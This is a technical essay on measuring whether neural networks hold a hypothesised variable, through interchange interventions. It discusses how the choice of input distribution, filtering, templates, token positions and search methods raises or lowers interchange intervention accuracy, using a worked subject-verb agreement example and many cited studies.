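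Which statistic is better depends on the purpose. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), which is about replacing simulations with models that take less computation, uses an average because policymakers often prefer some interventions to others, for instance because they cost less. An error on a policy that nobody would adopt then counts for little. Geiger and colleagues mention the opposite case, in which safety requires a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs, while faithfulness matters less for others.

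Tacit knowledge of a rule concerns every input in the domain, so the worst case seems to be the right score for it. But when each comparison is either 1 or 0, the worst case is a crude measure. A network that fails one swap in a million gets 0, the same as a network that fails every swap. We also can't determine the worst case from a sample, because a swap outside the sample may fail.

When the domain is small, an experimenter can run every combination of inputs instead of choosing some. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that compares two pairs of shapes. With three shapes and four positions, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The network passes every swap, so its average is 1.00 under any distribution, and P affects the score only when some swaps fail.

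### One network, three scores

Suppose a network has to choose "is" or "are" after subjects such as "the key to the cabinet by the door", which has depth 2. A site in the network holds the head noun's number at every depth, but the later layers read the site only if the base has depth 2 or less. In deeper sentences, the verb agrees with the last noun. Assume that singular and plural are equally common and that the last noun's number is independent of the head noun's.

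A swap into a base of depth 2 or less always succeeds, because the later layers read the number that the experimenter copied in. A swap into a deeper base has no effect on the verb, which still follows the last noun of the base. The high-level model predicts a verb that agrees with the head noun of the source, and the two match by chance half the time. The depth of the source makes no difference. If q is the probability that the base has depth 2 or less, then

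IIA = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5

| Distribution of base depths | q | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Only depths 0 to 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Depth n has probability (1/2)^(n+1) | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875 | 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.9375, or about 0.94 |
| Depths 0 to 9 are equally likely | 3/10 = 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 |

All three rows use the same network and alignment, and all three scores are correct. In the second distribution, as in ordinary text, subjects become rarer with each further modifier. Someone who sampled sentences from a corpus might therefore report 0.94 and attribute the missing 0.06 to noise, even though the network ignores the site in every sentence beyond depth 2. The third distribution reveals more of the problem, but its range is also arbitrary. With depths 0 to 99, the score would be 0.515, and no distribution can give equal weight to every depth when depth has no limit.

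The scores at each depth are more informative than any of these averages. They are 1.00 at depths 0, 1 and 2 and 0.50 at every greater depth, so a reader can see where the network changes and work out the average for any distribution over the depths tested. The lowest of them, 0.50, is also a better summary of the worst case than the 0 from the worst single swap. But the experimenter has to guess that depth is what matters. If the network ignored the site whenever the subject contained a relative clause, a table by depth could hide this.

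Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find the groups without guessing. They test inputs in pairs, swapping in both directions, and look for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs succeed. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to decide whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are comparisons between parts of the input and each is true half the time. Their high-level model had a single variable, the final answer, for which one site had an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true. Swaps mostly succeeded within each group and often failed between the groups.

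A site that holds only C would produce this pattern. "A and B" is true for a quarter of the inputs, so it has the same value in the base and the source with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625. All these swaps would succeed, because the final answer equals C when "A and B" is false and is always "true" when "A and B" is true. The other 37.5% of swaps would succeed only when C is true in the source, which is half the time. The expected IIA is 0.625 + 0.1875 = 0.8125, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured. An experimenter who used only inputs where "A and B" is false would get an IIA of 1.00 and wrongly conclude that the site holds the final answer.

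Sometimes changing the mix of inputs would barely change the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divides inputs into bands and swaps activations within and between them. For models with at least 160 million parameters, the IIA was at least 0.94 for all 20 pairs of different bands, and it differed from the score within bands by at most 0.004. However, these swaps replaced the whole state at the position where the model makes its prediction, so they are weaker evidence about any particular variable than swaps at a narrower site would be.

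### How many swaps are enough

The scores so far have been exact expected values, but a real experiment estimates them from a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides statistical tools for this. Experimenters must state the distributions of inputs and interventions before they report a score. The method then gives an interval that contains the true average with a chosen probability.

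One of Asiaee's experiments shows how strongly the second distribution can affect the result. The original network has two hidden layers of 512 units each and correctly classifies more than 98 per cent of test images of handwritten digits. The high-level model is a pruned copy whose second hidden layer keeps only the 256 units whose activations vary most across images. In each trial, Asiaee took two images, copied the activations of some of these 256 units from the run on one image into the run on the other, did the same in the pruned network, and checked whether both networks output the same digit. Each unit had the same probability p of being copied.

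With p = 0.1, which copies about 26 units, the two networks agreed in 99.0% of the trials. With p = 0.5, which copies about 128 units, they agreed in 68.9%. Presumably a layer that mixes two images half and half is often near the border between two digits, where the missing 256 units can change the answer. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures how often the pruned network matches the original after mild changes, and the second after severe ones. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions.

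The choice of similarity measure, the first of the three choices that Geiger and colleagues list, can also matter. Asiaee scored the networks both by whether they agreed on the digit and by how far apart their probabilities for all ten digits were. For p up to 0.2, the two measures gave results too close to tell apart. At p = 0.5, they gave 0.674 and 0.578, and their intervals did not overlap.

The simplest of Asiaee's intervals comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If an experimenter fixes the number of swaps n in advance and samples them independently, the estimate lies within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

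n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where log is the natural logarithm. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and log(2/δ) is about 3.69. An accuracy of ±0.05 then takes 738 swaps, and ±0.01 takes 18,445. With 200 swaps, ε is about 0.096, so 184 successes out of 200 are compatible with any true IIA from about 0.82 to 1.00. The size of the domain does not appear in the formula. The same 738 swaps are enough for Evans's hundred sentences and for a trillion pairs of English subjects, as long as the experimenter samples from the distribution that the score is about.

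The formula is not valid if an experimenter keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. To allow this, Asiaee uses intervals that hold at every sample size at once. The permitted error δ is divided among all possible stopping points, with 6δ/(π²n²) going to the nth, so that the shares add up to δ. The resulting interval is wider, extending 0.046 to each side after 5,000 swaps instead of 0.019. Another method narrows the interval when the results vary little, as they do when nearly all swaps succeed. For the pruned network at p = 0.1, this method took 64 trials to establish a score of at least 0.90, compared with 1,141 for the Hoeffding version.

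Asiaee also allows experimenters to look for failures by sampling suspicious cases more often. This doesn't distort the average if they weight each result by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. In the agreement example, bases deeper than 2 have probability 1/8 under the corpus-like distribution. An experimenter might sample them half the time, giving each deep swap a weight of (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4 and each shallow one a weight of (7/8)/(1/2) = 7/4. The expected score is still 1/2 × 7/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.9375, but half of the swaps now test the sentences where the network fails.

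Asiaee notes that these intervals concern only estimation. They indicate how close an estimate is to the average for a given measure and distribution, not whether the high-level model captures the network's causal structure. In the agreement example, a million swaps at depths 0 to 2 would all succeed, giving a 95 per cent interval of about 0.999 to 1.00, but the network would still not use the site at depth 3.

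### Causal scrubbing's sampling rule

Since the score depends so much on P, a principled way of choosing it would help. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) derives the swaps from the hypothesis. A hypothesis implies that certain swaps should make no difference, and causal scrubbing performs as many of these as it can in every run. It then compares the average performance of the altered network with that of the original.

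For the hypothesis that the verb depends only on a site that holds NUMBER, the procedure works as follows.

1. Pick a random sentence from the dataset as the base.
2. Pick a second sentence at random from all those whose head noun has the same number, and copy the site from its run.
3. Pick a third sentence at random from the whole dataset, and copy all the other activations in that layer from its run, since the hypothesis implies that they don't matter.
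4. Let the later layers compute the verb, and compare it with the correct verb for the base.

A hypothesis with several steps requires the same choices at each step, working back from the output to the input.

Under this rule, activations at each part of the network occur as often as they normally do. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 sentences, of which 600 have a singular head noun. The base is singular with probability 0.6, and each singular sentence then has a 1/600 chance of supplying the activations at a given part, so its overall chance is 0.6 × 1/600 = 1/1,000. For a plural sentence, the chance is 0.4 × 1/400, which is also 1/1,000. Each sentence therefore supplies these activations as often as it would in an ordinary run on a random sentence. Setting activations to zero or to their mean, by contrast, can put the network into states that no sentence produces. When a hypothesis has several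 variables, the rule also preserves how often their values occur together as inputs to the next step.

The rule removes much of the experimenter's freedom, but the experimenter still chooses the dataset. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can only use inputs in the dataset and cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together there. The swaps also depend on the hypothesis. In Redwood Research's test of a small network that classifies parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, adding a claim that made the hypothesis more specific reduced the recovered performance from 88 per cent to 72 per cent. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so the test is harder, and the two percentages are averages over different sets of swaps.

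A comparison of averages can also miss a failure completely, as it does when the four steps are applied to the agreement network with the corpus-like distribution of depths. Without swaps, the network is right on all shallow sentences and half of the deep ones, so its average accuracy is 0.9375. In the scrubbed runs, the third sentence determines whether the later layers read the site. This sentence is shallow with probability 0.875, and the verb is then right; otherwise the verb is right half the time, so the average is again 0.9375. Scrubbing lowers the accuracy on shallow bases from 1.00 to 0.94 and raises it on deep bases from 0.50 to 0.94. These changes cancel exactly in the average, as they would for any other mix of depths. The hypothesis would recover 100 per cent of the performance, even though it is false of every deep sentence.

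*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports that cancellation can let false hypotheses pass. Comparing outputs sentence by sentence would expose the failure here, and so would IIA, at least if the test set includes enough deep sentences. A co-author of the causal scrubbing method later wrote of being confused about how to interpret its numbers.

### Preparing for more than one distribution

Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, first posted in October 2025, require a high-level model to work under a range of distributions instead of trying to find the one right distribution. Their causal models include random outside influences, and they call the distribution of these influences the environment. They consider every environment within a chosen distance ε of the one they observed, and for each they average the error over interventions.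 They then look for the translation between the detailed model and the high-level one that minimizes the largest of these averages.

This takes the worst case over environments and the average over interventions. Felekis and colleagues chose the average because it is easier to compute. Only the observed environment counts when ε is near 0, and every possible environment counts as ε grows without limit.

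They measure the distance between two distributions by how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn the first into the second. In a simplified version for the agreement example, the distance is the average number of modifiers one has to add or remove per sentence, and the starting point is the corpus-like distribution, which has a score of 0.94. Adding a modifier to sentences of depth 2, which make up 1/8 of the total, lowers the score with the least change. With ε = 0.125, all of them can move to depth 3, which lowers q to 0.75 and the score to 0.875. With ε = 0.625, the sentences of depth 1, a quarter of the total, can move to depth 3 as well, and the score falls to 0.75. With ε = 2.125, every sentence can have depth 3 or more, and the score falls to 0.50.

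A list of scores for increasing ε shows how much a result depends on the test sentences resembling the original sample. The experimenter still has to run swaps at depth 3 to calculate these scores, because we can't infer what the network does there from the shallow sentences. Felekis and colleagues can calculate errors in unobserved environments because they know the equations of their models or estimate them from data.

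In linear simulations by Felekis and colleagues, the robust method did slightly worse than an otherwise similar non-robust method when the test data matched the training data, but better as they added noise to more of the test data. When all the test data had noise, the average error on coloured images of digits was 215 for the robust method and about 22,200 for the other. On data from battery manufacturing, the errors were 297 and 320, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs.

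The radius ε must also be chosen. Felekis and colleagues derive it from the number of observations, which makes sense when the true environment is fixed and the sample represents it imperfectly. For a recursive rule, the corpus may accurately show how often people use each depth, but the rule covers rare depths as much as common ones. A small ε gives very deep sentences almost no weight, because reaching them takes many added modifiers. If the agreement network read its site correctly up to depth 999 and ignored it from depth 1,000 on, its score for ε = 0.125 would be less than 0.0001 below 1.00.

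## How the choice of inputs can raise the score

The network in the agreement example scored from 0.50 to 1.00, depending on how many deep sentences the experimenter sampled. Several other choices can raise the score of a wrong hypothesis, and experimenters often make them for convenience or for reasons that seem sound.

### Inputs in which two features always go together

The online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a causal model with five variables, each 0 or 1. X1 and X2 are the inputs. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so X2 never affects the output. The experimenter uses only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), so X1 and X2 always have the same value in the experiment.

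This model stands in for the network. The high-level model is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and the output Y3 copies Y2. A correct alignment would match Y1 with X1, Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5. The post instead matches Y1 with X2, so the idle input is treated as the cause of the output. The test sets X3 and Y2 to the same value and compares the outputs.

| Input (X1, X2) | X3 and Y2 set to | Output X5 | Prediction Y3 |
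|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | not set | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | not set | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | not set | 1 | 0 |

The high-level model passes on both permitted inputs, (0,0) and (1,1), whatever value the experimenter gives X3. On (1,0) it fails even without an intervention, because Y1 takes the value of X2, while the output follows X1. If the experimenter swaps X3 between runs, the IIA is 1.00 when every source is a permitted input. It falls to 0.50 when all four inputs are equally common, because a swap succeeds only if X1 and X2 are equal in the source. According to the post, the definition of abstraction in Geiger and colleagues has the same problem.

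One commenter replied that an explanation may hold for only a narrow range of inputs as long as it states the condition, here X1 = X2. Networks do learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, and it would be a pity if we couldn't explain the typical cases. The post's author answered that the condition makes the high-level model's predictions correct but doesn't make the model a good explanation of what happens on those inputs.

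The author's answer seems right for tacit knowledge, because Evans asked for a state that helps to cause the responses, and X2 doesn't help to cause any of them, even on (0,0). The reply is also difficult to apply in practice, because an experimenter can state the condition only after noticing that the two features coincide, and nobody had noticed the watermark on the horse pictures.

Experimenters can fix this by varying the features independently. Two features with two values each have four combinations, and ten such features have 1,024, so experimenters have to choose which ones to separate. For example, most English plurals end in "s", so a test of grammatical number should include "men" and "children".

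### Pairs for which the swap should change nothing

A site with no influence on the verb can still pass a swap when the head nouns of the base and the source have the same number. To test whether a site has any influence, we need contrast pairs, in which the swap should change the output.

If a network always chooses the right verb, an idle site has an IIA equal to the share of pairs that are not contrast pairs. This share is 0.5 if singular and plural are equally common, and 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 if 80 per cent of the head nouns are singular. When the model has to name one of twelve months, an idle site would score only about 0.08, so an IIA of 0.7 is much better evidence for months than for verbs.

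Some studies control the share of swaps that should change the output. One experiment with logical formulas in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) set it to half. The IIA of one alignment fell to about 0.5 in the later layers, which is no better than an idle site. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, uses only contrast pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in only one feature, such as "the key near the doors" and "the keys near the doors".

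Contrast pairs do not reveal when a site is too large. In the agreement task, the predicted verb is always the source's verb, so copying an entire layer would pass every test. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying all positions of a layer between inputs of equal length has the same effect as replacing the whole input. An experimenter can catch this by adding a variable for tense. If the base is "Today the key" and the source is "Yesterday the dogs", swapping only the number should produce "are", while copying the whole layer would produce "were". The month task can already catch this, since the predicted answer, December, was the answer to neither of the two original questions.

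Pairs without a contrast are still useful for checking whether a swap disturbs the run and changes a verb that should have stayed the same. It is best to report their score separately from the score on pairs with a contrast.

### Keeping only the inputs the network answers correctly

Researchers have good reasons to discard inputs that the network gets wrong. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of abstraction they use implies that the network and the high-level model give the same outputs on all the inputs considered. A single wrong answer therefore refutes the hypothesis before any interchange intervention. Filtering also provides cleaner examples for training the search for a site. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, trained their search only on items that the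 model handled correctly.

Filtering the training items may not matter much. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which uses a method related to distributed alignment search, reports that removing the filter from training lowered the IIA on a small Gemma model only from 90.24 to 89.34 per cent. Shuffling which source went with which base during training lowered the IIA by between 0.07 and 1.34 percentage points. Filtering the test items is more serious, because it changes which inputs the score averages over.

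The agreement network shows how. Its verb is always right in bases of depth 0 to 2, but in deeper bases it follows the last noun and is right half the time. If q is the share of shallow bases before filtering, their share among the correctly answered bases is

q′ = q ÷ (q + (1 − q)/2)

If depth n has probability (1/2)^(n+1), q is 0.875 and q′ is 0.875/0.9375 = 0.933. If depths 0 to 9 are equally likely, q is 0.3 and q′ is 0.3/0.65 = 0.462.

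Every swap into a shallow base still succeeds. A swap into a deep base does not change the verb, which after filtering always agrees with the base's own head noun. Such a swap therefore succeeds only if the source's head noun has the same number as the base's, which happens half the time, and it fails on every contrast pair. The score is q′ + (1 − q′) × 0.5 on all pairs and q′ on contrast pairs.

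| Distribution of base depths | All bases, all pairs | Correct bases, all pairs | Correct bases, contrast pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth n has probability (1/2)^(n+1) | 0.94 | 0.933 + 0.067 × 0.5 = 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Depths 0 to 9 are equally likely | 0.65 | 0.462 + 0.538 × 0.5 = 0.73 | 0.46 |

Filtering raises the score on all pairs from 0.94 to 0.97 in the first distribution and from 0.65 to 0.73 in the second. Without the filter, restricting the test to contrast pairs would make no difference here, because the last noun of a deep base matches the source's number half the time. With the filter, the score on contrast pairs is the share of correctly answered bases in which the network uses the site. In the second distribution this share is 46 per cent, which is too high, because the network uses the site in only 30 per cent of all bases.

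Filtering can even be useful if the experimenter reports contrast pairs at each depth. At depth 3, the score is 0.50 without the filter, which might mean that the network uses the site half the time. The filter lowers the score to 0.00, which makes clear that the network ignores the site. The experimenter should also report how many bases the filter removed at each depth, since losing half the sentences from depth 3 on is itself a warning sign.

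The filter also makes it harder to compare models. The smallest model that Arora and colleagues tested was right on 62 per cent of the items and the largest on 89 per cent. If an experimenter filtered the items for each model separately, the two scores would be averages over different sentences, and the weaker model's sentences would probably be easier.

### Few templates and a small vocabulary

Suppose a test's only subject nouns are "man" and "men". A site that distinguishes these two words would pass every swap, even if the network stored the number of "key" somewhere else. The score would be correct for "man" and "men" but would provide little evidence about the head-noun rule.

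Published studies of syntax mostly build their pairs from templates. Arora and colleagues started from SyntaxGym, an older collection whose test suites have fewer than 50 items each. They cut the items into matching parts and recombined the parts in the slots of a template. A suite with 20 subjects, 5 prepositions and 20 other nouns would produce 2,000 phrases this way, but still only 20 subjects. For each task, they used 400 pairs to search for a site and 100 different pairs from the same template to test it, so most of the words in the test pairs had probably appeared in the search.

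The need for pairs also affects which constructions enter the benchmark. Arora and colleagues dropped the two suites of centre-embedded sentences because they could not build pairs from them in which both sentences were grammatical. A test of a recursive rule would need centre-embedded sentences.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used a wider range of templates. In a filler-gap construction, a word or phrase at the front of a clause leaves a gap later on, as "what" does in "I wonder what the lion ate". They studied seven such constructions and wrote four templates for each, with one or two clauses and an animate or inanimate filler ("who" or "what"). A direction found on sentences with one filler had less effect on sentences with the other, even within the same construction, although grammarians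 would not expect the choice between "who" and "what" to affect the structure. An experimenter who had used only "who" would have seen the stronger effect and had no reason to suspect that it depended on the word.

The network's expected output words also matter. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, warn that researchers who use a single output word per construction may find a mechanism for that word and mistake it for a mechanism for the construction. They drew on a larger vocabulary and used several output words. But for words such as "any", which need a negation, a question or a similar context, they could use only "any" and "ever", because no others fit all eight of their constructions.

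Sentences from real texts would be more varied than templated ones. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald say they would like to use them, but matched pairs are hard to find outside templates. Kumon and Yanaka examined naturally occurring sentences with filler-gap constructions and found the same pattern as in their templated sentences.

### Searching for an alignment and testing it on similar inputs

Distributed alignment search only considers rotations of a layer's activations. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the search may use any reversible function instead. They proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network, as far as interchange interventions can show, if five conditions hold:

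- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

The proof relies on the fact that the activations identify the input. In outline, the function can turn each state into the variable's value and a code for the whole input. A swap combines the source's value with the base's code. If the base's own value was different, no ordinary run produces this combination, so the function can translate it back into any activations that lead to the predicted output. The function then works much like Davies's lookup machine List, with an entry for each combination.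 The swap succeeds because of this table instead of the network.

Sutter and colleagues also searched with flexible functions built from small reversible networks. In one task, a language model reads that two people found something and one of them gave it to the other, and has to name the recipient. The hypothesis was that a single variable records the order in which the names appear. The researchers tested Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learnt the task, but the flexible functions reached near-perfect IIA even on untrained models with random weights. These untrained models do not meet the fifth condition, so the problem also arises in cases the theorem does not cover. With rotations, IIA came close to perfect only in the fully trained large model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did.

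Another experiment used a small network that was trained to compute a logical formula in one particular way, so the right answer was known. When the search was given the layer where the network had been trained to do this, rotations gave a perfect IIA for the algorithm it used and about 0.75 for a different algorithm with the same outputs. Flexible functions gave nearly perfect scores for both. Restricting the search to rotations therefore helps distinguish the algorithm a network uses from others with the same outputs, but it assumes that the network stores its variables in a form that a rotation can isolate.

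The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues note that it guarantees nothing about unseen inputs. In one of their results, for a hypothesis that fitted the network badly, the flexible search reached an IIA above 0.99 on its own training swaps with 1,000 swaps, but stayed below 0.55 with 1.28 million.

Even when the test sentences are new, reusing names from the search can raise the score. The near-perfect scores on untrained language models came from test sentences that were not used in the search, but the same names appeared in both sets. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the search and the test, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still had a perfect score with the flexible function and a fairly high one with a rotation.

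As another check, Arora and colleagues repeated the search with meaningless answers. Instead of "he" and "she", for example, the swap had to produce "dog" and "give". They measured effects on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no effect. In the largest model, distributed alignment search scored 9.95, and a simpler method that does not use the outputs of the swaps scored 3.42. Subtracting the effects on the meaningless task changed the figures to 2.48 and 3.79. Much of the search's advantage came from its ability to produce whatever answers it was trained on.

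Using new inputs does not remove every such advantage. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying one learnt direction often moves the output further than copying the whole state containing it. In one model's last state before the output, copying the direction had three times the effect of copying the whole state. The effects of the separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so copying the rest of the state must have moved the output in the opposite direction by about twice the whole state's effect. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, so it selects such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the search to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

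This can raise the IIA. Suppose the score for "are" minus the score for "is" is −2.2 on the base, and copying the whole state at a site adds 1.0. The result is −1.2, so the verb stays "is". A learnt direction that adds 3.0 raises the result to 0.8, and the verb changes to "are". This counts as a success in the IIA, although the network's own difference between the two states is too small to change the verb. The excess also appears on test pairs, so holding out inputs does not reveal it. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend copying the whole state at the same site for comparison. When that already changes the verb, the excess shows only in the size of the effect, not in the IIA.

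Choosing the best of many sites also raises the score. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of small language models, covers 12 layers and six positions in the sentence, or 72 sites. If 72 useless sites were each tested on 100 swaps, and every swap had an independent 50% chance of success, the best site would score about 0.62 on average. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing the site on one set of pairs and measuring its score on another.

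### What held-out words, templates and lengths control for

Experimenters can choose what to leave out of the search and use only in the test. Each choice guards against a different way a site could pass without holding the variable in general.

| Kept for the test | Success is evidence against | The site may still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Memorised pairs | Particular words |
| Words | A link to particular words | One sentence frame |
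| Templates | A link to one frame | A limited range of lengths |
| Lengths | A limit below the lengths tested | A limit beyond them |

In the task with names, the untrained model's result depended on whether the test words were held out. Kumon and Yanaka used a separate vocabulary for one of their test sets. The results of distributed alignment search changed considerably between the familiar and the new words, whereas copying whole components without any search gave consistent results. Translation is an even stricter test. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues studied fifteen languages and found that a direction learnt in one language also had an effect in others, and that the effect was larger when the two languages had similar syntax. The direction also worked with grammatical answers that had not appeared in the search. This counts against the explanation that it linked translated words instead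 of structures, which it could have done because the templates matched across languages.

Held-out templates test whether the site serves the rule or only one type of sentence. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald searched on six filler-gap constructions and tested on the seventh. The effects were well above those on unrelated constructions, but noticeably weaker for embedded questions and relative clauses than for the others. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) uses intermediate cases. It studies questions such as "What did she go to the shop and buy?", which is acceptable, although many questions of the same form are not. The search used only clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, and the doubtful ones then tended to fall between them along the learnt direction. There would be no reason to expect that order if the direction merely separated two sets of training sentences.

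For a recursive rule, held-out lengths matter most. New nouns and prepositions at depths 0 to 2 would not expose the agreement network.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald tested directions from one-clause sentences on sentences with two clauses. The effect was strong from the filler to the first noun, dropped at the first verb and partly recovered by the second verb. The early effect is weak evidence that the directions generalize to longer sentences, because the models process text from left to right and the two kinds of sentence are identical up to the first noun. The drop is also hard to interpret, because the first verb of a two-clause sentence must be able to introduce another clause, as "say" and "know" can, so the words changed along with the length. To separate the two, an experimenter would also have to include one-clause sentences with those verbs in the search for directions.

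## How the choice of inputs can lower the score

A network can have a single state for the rule and still get a low score. Swaps can fail because the experimenter copies the state from the wrong token or pairs unsuitable sentences, or because the later layers can't handle long inputs.

### Base and source of different length

A language model computes activations for every token at every layer, so an experimenter must choose both a token and a layer. An example in *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, copies activations at index 3 from "The capital of Italy is" into "The capital of Spain is". Counting from zero, index 3 is the country in both prompts, so the swap works.

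Swapping the second token would not work with the base "The key on the table" and the source "The old dogs near the gate", because it would replace the state of "key" with the state of "old". A model that reads from left to right has not reached "dogs" when it processes "old", so this state cannot hold the number of the subject. Suppose that half of all sentences have such an adjective, and that the network stores and reads the number only at the head noun. If the experimenter always swaps the second token, only the quarter of pairs in which neither sentence has an adjective will receive the right state. The IIA on contrast pairs is then between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on which verb the network produces when "old" overwrites "key". The position of the last token before the verb also changes with depth. It is token 2 in "The key", token 5 in "The key on the table" and token 8 after one more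 phrase.

The most cautious solution is to swap only between sentences whose tokens line up. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) requires all five word boundaries to fall at the same tokens in both sentences, because two sentences of equal total length can still have word boundaries at different tokens. After this and several other checks, 252 of 1,984 pairs remained. The loss is greater still for a recursive rule, because requiring aligned tokens removes every swap between different depths.

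Aligning tokens by role keeps those swaps. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) labels the subject, the last token of the preposition and the final token, and also tests sentences with relative clauses or with nothing between subject and verb. It uses only single-token nouns and verbs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) allows longer expressions by dividing each input into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. It uses the spans to add up the importance of connections, but swapping states between a one-token span and a two-token span still requires deciding which tokens to pair. The spans also have to occur in the same order in every input, so a list that includes "second prepositional phrase" fits only some depths. Roles that every sentence has, such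 as the head noun and the last token before the verb, work at every depth.

Experimenters can also search for the token position. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) mentions trying every token and reporting the highest IIA, which inflates the score, as picking the best site always does. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to choose the tokens in the base and the source. They tested it on a benchmark that scores swaps higher if they change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. Their method scored 84.7, compared with 76.0 for a method that always used the entity's last token.

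Some of this gain may come from the search's freedom to treat base and source differently, instead of from better positions. For three-token city names, the search mostly copied the source's last token into the base's second-last token. A version that had to treat base and source alike scored only 76.9. Sun and colleagues warn that such a powerful method may inject information into a network instead of finding what is there. A role taken from the grammar is therefore safer, even if it scores lower.

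A state copied from the right token may still behave differently at a new position. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave a model sentences about where two people live and changed the apparent positions of the states for the people and the countries. Moving the people's states past each other had almost no effect, but moving the countries' states had a small effect because the model gave a country a higher probability the later it appeared, regardless of which person lived there. An experimenter who knows of such a bias can measure it separately and need not treat it as evidence against the site.

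### States that no sentence produces

The state copied from the source and the rest of the base's layer may never occur together in an ordinary run. Suppose that a site holds a number n, which is positive for plural and negative for singular subjects and has the size 1 + depth. The rest of the layer records the depth r, and the later layers compute

"are" minus "is" = n − 3 × max(0, |n| − r − 2)

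| Run | n | r | "are" minus "is" | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural sentence, depth 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |
| Plural sentence, depth 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | are |
| Singular base of depth 3, plural source of depth 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | are |
| Singular base of depth 0, plural source of depth 3 | 4 | 0 | −2 | is |

In every real sentence |n| − r − 2 equals −1, so the last term is zero and n alone determines the verb. The network has one state for number, and this state helps to explain every response. But when the experimenter copies a plural state from a long source into a short base, the last term becomes nonzero and reverses the verb. Singular sources do not cause this reversal, so half of the contrast pairs with a source of depth 3 and a base of depth 0 fail.

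*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) studied how often interventions produce unnatural states and when this matters. Its argument is geometrical. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this. The paper also examined three common methods, including distributed alignment search, in language models with seven or eight billion parameters. With each method, the altered states were further from the natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other.

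Such a divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. If the next layer uses only the difference between two activations, adding 1 to both doesn't change its output. If later layers use only the sign of a value, changing its magnitude has no effect. The formula above would give the right verb for n = 4 and r = 0 without its last term, although no sentence produces that combination.

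Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. They built a small network that assigns an input to class A when its score is positive, and added the average difference between classes A and B to states from class B. The network then answered A, as intended, but in one of the two cases the whole score came from a unit that had been inactive in every natural run. In an extended version of the network, the same altered state led to A in some contexts and to a third class in others, so testing only the contexts that led to A would have missed the change.

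Grant and colleagues are therefore mainly concerned with misleading successes, but a silent pathway can also cause a failure. Whether it does harm depends on the claim. In their slides, they distinguish between finding "a" pathway that does something and finding "the" pathway that does it. Evans's criterion concerns the causes of a speaker's actual responses, so if a swap succeeds or fails only because of a pathway that no sentence activates, the result is not evidence for or against tacit knowledge.

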